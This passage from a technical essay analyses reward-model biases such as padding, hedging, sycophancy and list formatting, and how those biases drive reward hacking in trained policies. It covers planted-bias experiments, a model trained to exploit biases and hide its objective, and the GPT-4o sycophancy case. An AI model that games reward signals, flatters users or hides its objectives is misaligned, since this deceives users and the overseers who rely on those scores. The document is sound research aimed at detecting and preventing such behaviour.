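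| Reward model | Prefers short correct solution to wrong one | Prefers padded correct solution to wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
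| Skywork-V2-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it scored padded solutions higher. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was padded, which the researchers attributed to developers overcorrecting for the old preference.

Yet the correlations given earlier show that the newer models tend to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2. The prompts are different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who saw only the correlations would expect padding to raise scores, and on these maths problems it lowers them.

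The results on hedging also show why features need to be named precisely. "I'm not entirely sure" lowers a response's score with the models in the table, but a precise confidence range is among the six suspected biases that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B. The comparison is loose because the reward models differ, but "expresses uncertainty" may well be too broad to have one effect.

The order of the possible answers in a prompt also matters. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, the older model did better if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first. On maths questions, the gap was 37 percentage points for the older model and between 4 and 24 for the others.

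The evidence is weaker for the fifth suspected bias in *One Bias After Another*, a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.4. The researchers didn't edit the responses, so a style could correlate with high scores only because that language model writes better answers.

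In the same paper, the researchers try to remove each bias from inside the model. They subtract the average internal state for responses without the feature from the average for responses with it, which gives a direction in the model's internal state. They then delete everything along that direction before the model computes its score. For hedging, this reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 percentage points to roughly zero.

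The change failed for agreement with the user, because the reward models also use the user's opinion when it is right. Before the change, when the user suggested the correct answer, the Allen AI model got 96% of the maths questions right that it otherwise got wrong. Afterwards this fell to 28%, and the model favoured wrong suggestions even more often than before. The effect of a user's opinion on a reward model depends on whether the opinion is correct, and a single main effect describes this interaction poorly.

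### Who decides what counts as a bias?

The change in score shows how the reward model behaves, but calling it a bias requires a standard for what the model should prefer. The maths problems provide one, since a correct solution is still better than a wrong one after it has been padded. Reward Auditor, by Zang and colleagues, also needs no judge for its tests with typos and reformatting, because these changes shouldn't affect which response is better. But most of what people ask chatbots has no answer key, and many edits do affect quality.

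Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and expect the choice of judge to matter little, because they consider the biases they found plainly undesirable. This is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional. Another of the ten biases is adding a short checklist for reporting bad behaviour to a platform or the police when users ask for help with things like cheating. Some people would want a chatbot to do both of these things, and more data from the same judge can't settle that disagreement about values.

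The search can also miss biases that the judge shares with the reward model. It discards any feature the judge prefers, so if both overrate a confident tone, for example, the search will never report it. This is a real risk because developers train many language models on similar preference data. Using a second judge helps only if it doesn't share the same bias.

Even a good judge misses some problems, because the 50% cut-off ignores the size of a preference. The judge was exactly indifferent to "Hope this helps!", so the phrase doesn't count as a bias. But the reward model adds about 0.92 points for it, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 72% chance of being preferred. That chance should be 50% if the phrase is worth nothing. Comparing the judge's preference rate with the rate implied by the reward model's scores would catch this problem, and would also show when a reward model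 over-rewards a good feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using people as the standard. On its measure of how strongly preferences lean towards a feature, reward models scored 60.1% for length and people scored 33.7%. For jargon, the scores were 47.5% and 20.9%. Training on edited pairs lowered the reward models' scores to 45.2% for length and about 23% for jargon. Reward models are meant to predict human preferences, so people are a better standard than a language model, though an imperfect one because jargon can impress people too.

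He and colleagues use a looser human standard. They count a behaviour as a possible bias if it raises the score and the annotators preferred the other response. But the annotators may have preferred it for an unrelated reason, such as a factual error in the response they rejected, in which case the behaviour might be harmless.

It makes sense to report the change in score and the judge's verdict separately, as Wang and colleagues do in their full results. Readers who disagree with the judge can then apply their own standard without repeating the experiment.

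### Combining edited pairs with random designs

Edited pairs test one feature at a time and leave the rest of the response unchanged. Random designs vary many features at once and test all of them, including ones nobody suspected, but they can't test features the experimenter didn't choose to vary. The search for edited pairs isn't limited to a fixed set of features, so it could move from typos to triple spaces, but it isn't guaranteed to cover any particular set.

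Random designs are also more efficient once there is a list of candidate features. With eight candidates, adding each one separately to an original response gives nine texts per prompt, and each effect is the difference between the scores of just two texts. If the rewriter's accidental changes give each text's score a variance of s², each estimated effect has a variance of 2s². If all eight features instead vary at random across nine texts, every text helps to estimate every effect, and regression reduces the variance to about 4s²/9, which is 4.5 times smaller. For k features the advantage is about (k + 1)/2, as long as interactions are small and the rewriter can handle that many instructions at once.

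The advantage of edited pairs is realism, because a small edit to a real response keeps everything else at its usual setting. This suggests adapting the two-stage screening described earlier, with random variation on the first half of the prompts and edited pairs on the second:

1. Collect candidates from a language model that has seen scored responses, as in the evolutionary search, and add features from published lists.
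2. Vary them at random, about eight at a time, and keep those with a clear effect, either overall or within a topic.
3. Test the survivors with edited pairs, using natural responses, double rewrites and at least two rewriters that played no part in the screening.
4. Only then ask a judge, or preferably people, which of the confirmed preferences are undesirable.

Running the judge last saves money, since calls to the judge were the main cost for Wang and colleagues. It also keeps the judge's preferences from determining which features the experimenter sees.

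Writing features as code would make the screening more reliable. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They developed this method for ordinary text classifiers. In one of their datasets, which labels pairs of sentences by whether the second contradicts the first, the word "never" multiplies the odds of the "contradiction" label by 2.86. They look for such patterns in one part of the data, check them in another, and then have a language model edit the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning. They run the program again to confirm that the pattern is gone.

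The edits showed that the BERT classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, and the RoBERTa classifier on only six. They revealed no pattern that classifiers of positive and negative reviews relied on. Finding a pattern in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the statistical steps of their method on the preference data in RewardBench 2, so those results describe the dataset and not any reward model.

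Screening can also help find new candidate features. After fitting a regression on the known features, the experimenter can show the language model the responses whose scores the regression predicts worst, instead of the highest and lowest scorers. The known features don't explain the differences among these responses, so the language model is less likely to propose length or lists again. New proposals that improve the predictions on fresh prompts go into the next round of screening.

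## Whether measured preferences predict reward hacking

A reverse correlation experiment measures how the reward model's score changes, on average, when ordinary responses are varied. Training optimizes for the highest-scoring responses, which may be very different from the ones the experimenter varied. A compliment that adds 0.3 points in an experiment could therefore appear in every answer after training, or in none.

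### What a policy learns first

For weak optimisation, a short calculation connects the two. Write π₀ for the original policy and π for the policy in training. The usual penalty for drifting away from π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × (divergence of π from π₀).

A small β means a weak penalty, and so strong optimisation. The best possible policy is

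π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rearranging the objective, which equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π_β. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Now let f be the amount of some feature in a response, such as the number of bullet points. Write E₀ for an average over the original policy's responses and E_β for an average over the trained policy's. Then

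E_β[f] = E₀[f exp(r/β)] / E₀[exp(r/β)].

When β is large compared with the spread of the scores, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Substituting this and dropping the terms in 1/β² leaves

E_β[f] ≈ E₀[f] + Cov₀(f, r)/β.

The expected amount of the feature shifts by the feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. This covariance is taken over the policy's own responses to each prompt. A classification image is also a covariance with the score, but it uses variation that the experimenter supplies.

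If the feature is simply present or absent, and a share p of the original responses have it, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (mean score with the feature − mean score without it).

In a coin-flip experiment, p is one half and the difference in means is the main effect. In the policy's own responses, p may be tiny, and the difference in means also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature. If the score is a weighted sum of features with weights w, then

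Cov₀(f_i, r) = w_i Var₀(f_i) + sum over the other features j of w_j Cov₀(f_i, f_j).

A feature with a weight of zero can therefore become more common in training, and so can one with a negative weight.

### A word that came with good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't mention it. They had GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a new reward model on the rankings.

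Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. The reward model therefore couldn't learn from those pairs whether an answer was preferred for the word or for its quality.

Hahm and colleagues then used edited pairs of answers to measure the reward model's preference for the word "AI". Answers with the word scored 5.84 on average and similar answers without it scored 5.23, a gap of 0.61 points. The version with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. In the policy's own responses, those with the word scored 6.57 and those without it scored −1.91. Most of this 8.48-point gap comes from differences in the quality of the answers.

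Before training, 19.4% of the responses contained the word, so the covariance is 0.194 × 0.806 × 8.48, or about 1.33. With β = 20, the predicted shift is 1.33/20, or 6.6 percentage points. If we replace 8.48 with the effect from the edited pairs, the predicted shift is only half a percentage point.

The table compares the approximation with an exact calculation for a simplified case in which every response with the word scores 6.57 and every response without it scores −1.91. The gap between these scores is 8.48, so the odds of the word multiply by exp(8.48/β). The last column shows the same calculation with a gap of 0.61.

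| β | Approximation | Exact, with the gap in the policy's responses | Exact, with the gap in edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7% | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| 20 | 26.0% | 26.9% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 45.9% | 56.8% | 21.4% |
| 1 | 152% | 99.9% | 30.7% |

The approximation works well at the top of the table and gives an impossible answer at the bottom. (The example also pools all the prompts. Some of the 8.48 points may reflect differences between prompts, which training can't exploit.)

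Real training was far beyond the weak regime. When Hahm and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with β set to 0.001, the share of responses with "AI" rose to 100%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also raised it to 100%. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses without changing the policy, raised the share from 20% to 60% with n = 16.

The edited pairs predicted the right direction of change for this reward model, but the wrong one for four reward models from other developers. All four scored the version with "AI" lower. The pairs described these reward models correctly, but they implied that the word would disappear from the policy's responses, and best-of-n sampling with each of the four made it more common. A Skywork model, for example, gave the edited version with the word an average of 3.18, against 7.70 without it. Among the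 policy's own responses, the same model gave an average of −6.34 to those with the word and −37.4 to those without.

Two further experiments separate the effect of the learned preference for "AI" from the effect of a link between the word and answer quality. When Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose answers were equally good with and without "AI", best-of-n sampling no longer increased the word's share. They also used PPO to train two ordinary models, which had no link between the word and quality, against reward models that had learned from the biased rankings. The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The learned preference therefore has an effect by itself, but a far smaller one than when the policy also links the word to quality.

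They built that tie on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training produces one as strong. Weaker ties also have some effect. When answers that mentioned "AI" were only slightly better, the share still tripled, from 11.0% to 33.2%.

An experimenter needs both measurements because they predict different stages of optimisation. The covariance in the policy's samples predicts which features will become more common first. The effect in edited pairs better predicts which features will remain after strong optimisation, provided that the policy can learn to write the good answer without the word. If removing a word always raises the score, the highest-scoring response can't contain it. Best-of-n sampling never reaches this later stage because it only chooses among responses that the policy already writes.

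### When the score and the quality part ways

The approximation holds only at the start of training, but an exact version holds throughout. As 1/β increases, the average amount of a feature changes at a rate equal to Cov_β(f, r), the feature's covariance with the score across responses from the policy at that β. This covariance can change as the policy does, so it has to be measured again during training.

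This also explains overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the responses have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). Let f be the quality of a response as people would judge it. Average quality improves while the covariance between f and the score is positive, meaning that better responses tend to score higher. It peaks when the covariance reaches zero and falls once the covariance turns negative.

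Length is the classic example. Longer answers from an untrained policy often contain more information, so length and quality are correlated at first. Once every answer contains the information, most of the remaining variation in length is padding. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers responded. They added a length penalty to several training methods and created a version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers, that estimates each win rate as if the two answers were equally long. The example is somewhat dated, since the newer reward models discussed earlier gave padded maths solutions lower scores.

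Nobody can plot the quality curve directly for an ordinary reward model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding a known bias to a language model that grades responses against a list of criteria. They use the grader's own score as a proxy for quality. A second grader adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response has a chosen feature, and the policy trains on the total. The eight training runs cover each combination of four features (particular words, blessings, self-praise and a rigid format) and two sets of tasks.

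In six of the runs, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Performance also fell on a health benchmark, where the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, so an experiment that measured only the effect of each feature would have found eight equal preferences. Yet two policies never exploited the bonus, and the other six began exploiting it anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the features rewarded in those two runs were too rare in the responses to the tasks. This fits the covariance formula, in which the bonus contributes only 0.5 × p(1 − p), or about 0.0005 if one response in a thousand has the feature.

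For the other six runs, they looked at how often the feature appeared in successful responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature among successes divided by the odds among failures. On the instruction-following tasks, the results were:

| Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
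| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The health tasks gave the same order, with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 and starting points of 68, 91 and 460. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature is associated with failure, so its covariance with the original score is negative and works against the bonus. Six runs are a small sample, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

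The rigid format also spread more slowly than the other features once exploitation started. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Experiments on a reward model could not reveal this difference, because it is a property of the policy.

### Lists and bold text

The planted bonuses were large and deliberate. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues studied a subtler source of bias, a few hundred slanted examples in the training data. They began with about 72,000 preference pairs, from which they had removed every response with lists or bold text. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had lists or bold text and the other was the same text without that formatting. They tested each reward model on 200 edited pairs per format.

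| Biased pairs added | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

Each row describes two reward models, one with added list pairs and one with added bold pairs. About a hundred list pairs in 72,000 were enough to give a reward model a clear preference for lists.

For the training experiments, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a reward model biased toward both bold text and lists, which chose the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time. They applied three training methods to a policy that rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, the reward model labels the original policy's responses once. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses after each round and the reward model labels those. In PPO, the reward model also scores new responses, but does so throughout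 training.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 45% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |
| Iterative DPO | 27% | 56% |

The edited pairs predicted the direction of both changes but would not have predicted their sizes, because the two win rates were nearly equal while lists and bold text increased by very different amounts. With offline DPO, lists gained 18 percentage points and bold text only 4, which is consistent with the covariance being small for a rare feature. With iterative DPO, bold text gained about as many points as lists, and its odds rose by a factor of about 99, compared with 3.4 for lists. A rare feature increases slowly at first, but each round of new responses contains more examples of it that can be rewarded in the next round.

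The policy also got better at answering questions. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33% during iterative DPO, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only that number.

The reward model without added pairs chose the list version 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from indifference with 200 pairs. Yet lists became more common when the researchers used it for offline DPO on another policy. Lists probably occurred alongside other features that the reward model scored highly, as "AI" did. The reward model could also have had a few strong preferences that the 51% figure doesn't reflect.

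### Searching for failures directly

Random edits sample the responses around ordinary ones evenly, whereas a policy in training moves toward particular kinds of response. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, imitate the policy by using the reward model to guide the search. To find a bad response with a high score, they start from a language model trained to write bad responses. At each step they pick whichever of its five most likely next tokens gives the text so far the highest score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find a good response with a low score, they start from a well-behaved model and pick the token that gives the lowest score.

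They compared this with random edits and with asking a language model to change named attributes. Both simpler methods failed to find good responses with unduly low scores, and the guided search succeeded. For bad responses with unduly high scores, the simpler methods did about as well as the guided search. That second kind of failure matters more for reward hacking, because a policy moves towards high scores. (Unduly low scores also do harm, by steering the policy away from good answers.)

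Some of the failures aren't clearly mistakes by the reward model. For a prompt asking what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the search produced a refusal that scored −3.6, well below the 0.7 for a reply that recommends dirt or cat litter. But the refusal contains garbled phrases such as "a bad rabbbiath" and "a positive repleaos". Pathmanathan and Huang had other language models check that each response was still harmless or harmful, which doesn't show that it was still good. The search also relies on the scores of half-finished responses, which Nikulkov found are barely better than chance in ordinary reward models.

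The search was still useful for repairing the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang built corrected pairs from 5% of the training data and retrained the model from scratch. On average, this improved its resistance to changes such as misspellings and padding by 35% to 45%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by one or two percentage points. They say that the search finds examples of failures, not the reasons for them. Reverse correlation could find the reasons by using each failure as a base response for random edits.

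### A planted list of biases

None of these studies measured many preferences and then checked which of them a policy exploited. The best starting point for such a test is an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, trained a language model on the documents, and then trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

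*Diff Mining* (2026) lists several false beliefs about reward model biases that were given to the policy. One is that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and another is that they penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. No real reward model had these biases. *Diff Mining* looks for the beliefs in the policy by comparing its token predictions before and after training, and finds "chocolate" and "Kotlin" among the tokens that reveal them.

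To test a probe of reward models, someone would have to build the biases into a scorer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came close in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They repeated the experiment on an open model with 70 billion parameters and used a classifier as the reward, which counts how many biases apply to the prompt and appear in the response. Adding that count to an ordinary reward model's score would give a scorer with known biases.

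Adding known preferences to a reward model's scores would give a fair test of any probe, as with the planted preferences described earlier, because the right answers are known and don't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a bias. Running the same probe on the original reward model would separate the planted preferences from those it already had. Training a policy on the modified scores would then show whether the preferences with the largest measured effects were the ones the policy exploited.

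Random variation would have trouble finding the preferences on a list like this. If one prompt in a thousand asks for Kotlin code, a sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none. A researcher choosing eight attributes to vary would not think to include chocolate, although deleting ingredients from a recipe that already contained chocolate would reveal its effect.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the reward, but training still made the policy exploit them more often. No probe of the scorer could predict this increase. The policy had been exposed to descriptions of these biases in the documents, and rewarding it for exploiting other biases seems to have taught it to exploit these as well.

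### Two cases from production

Laboratories rarely publish what their reward signals favour, but OpenAI has twice explained how one went wrong. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. By 2023, researchers had already documented sycophancy in models trained with human feedback, and the reward models in *One Bias After Another* still showed it in 2026.

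OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

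A combined reward can reward flattery even when its main signal penalizes flattery. Suppose that flattery lowers the main signal by 0.5 points and raises the users' signal by 1 point. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and the users' signal 20%, flattery lowers the total by 0.2 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the total by 0.1 points. Someone who had measured flattery's effect on each signal could have calculated this change of sign before training, and someone who had run the experiment on the combined reward would have seen it directly. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no such measurements, so the explanation is plausible but undemonstrated.

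The second case is better documented. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and it kept spreading in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

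OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison uses the policy's own samples, so it has the same sign as the covariance. It doesn't establish that the words themselves raised the score, since they may have appeared in the more playful answers, but this distinction hardly matters for explaining why the words spread.

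The signal applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI suggests this happened because later training reused some of the model's own responses, including some that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause and removed the signal, and it had the same tendency.

### Which habits random variation could have caught

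A probe that varies responses at random works best on features that are common, easy to switch on and off, and rewarded in most contexts. The table applies these criteria to the cases above.

| Habit | Could random edits have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Lists and bold text | Yes, though not how far each would spread |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably, with agreement as one of the attributes and the combined reward as the score |
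| "AI", with the reward model trained on the biased rankings | Yes, but the effect would have looked about 14 times too small |
| "AI", with the outside reward models | No, the measured effect has the wrong sign |
| Goblins | Only with base responses from the Nerdy personality that already contained them |
| Chocolate in recipes | Only with recipes among the prompts |
| Goblins outside the Nerdy personality, and the biases left out of the reward | No, the reward didn't favour them there |

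Triple spaces belong with the cases it would miss, along with anything else that a policy reaches only after many steps of search.

Testing words could take less work than editing responses, because training already produces many scored responses. For every word in the vocabulary, a developer could compare the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without it. With 50,000 words, the threshold after correction for multiple tests is about 4.9 standard errors. If a word appears in 1% of responses and those score half a standard deviation higher, about 10,000 responses are enough to detect the difference. If the word appears in one response in 10,000, detecting the same difference takes almost a million.

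The comparison would flag "goblin" and "AI" while they were still uncommon, even with the outside reward models, where edited pairs predict the wrong direction. It would also flag many harmless words that occur in good answers. Random edits could then separate the words that themselves raise the score from those that merely tend to appear in good answers. Because the covariance changes with the policy, a developer would have to repeat the comparison periodically during training.
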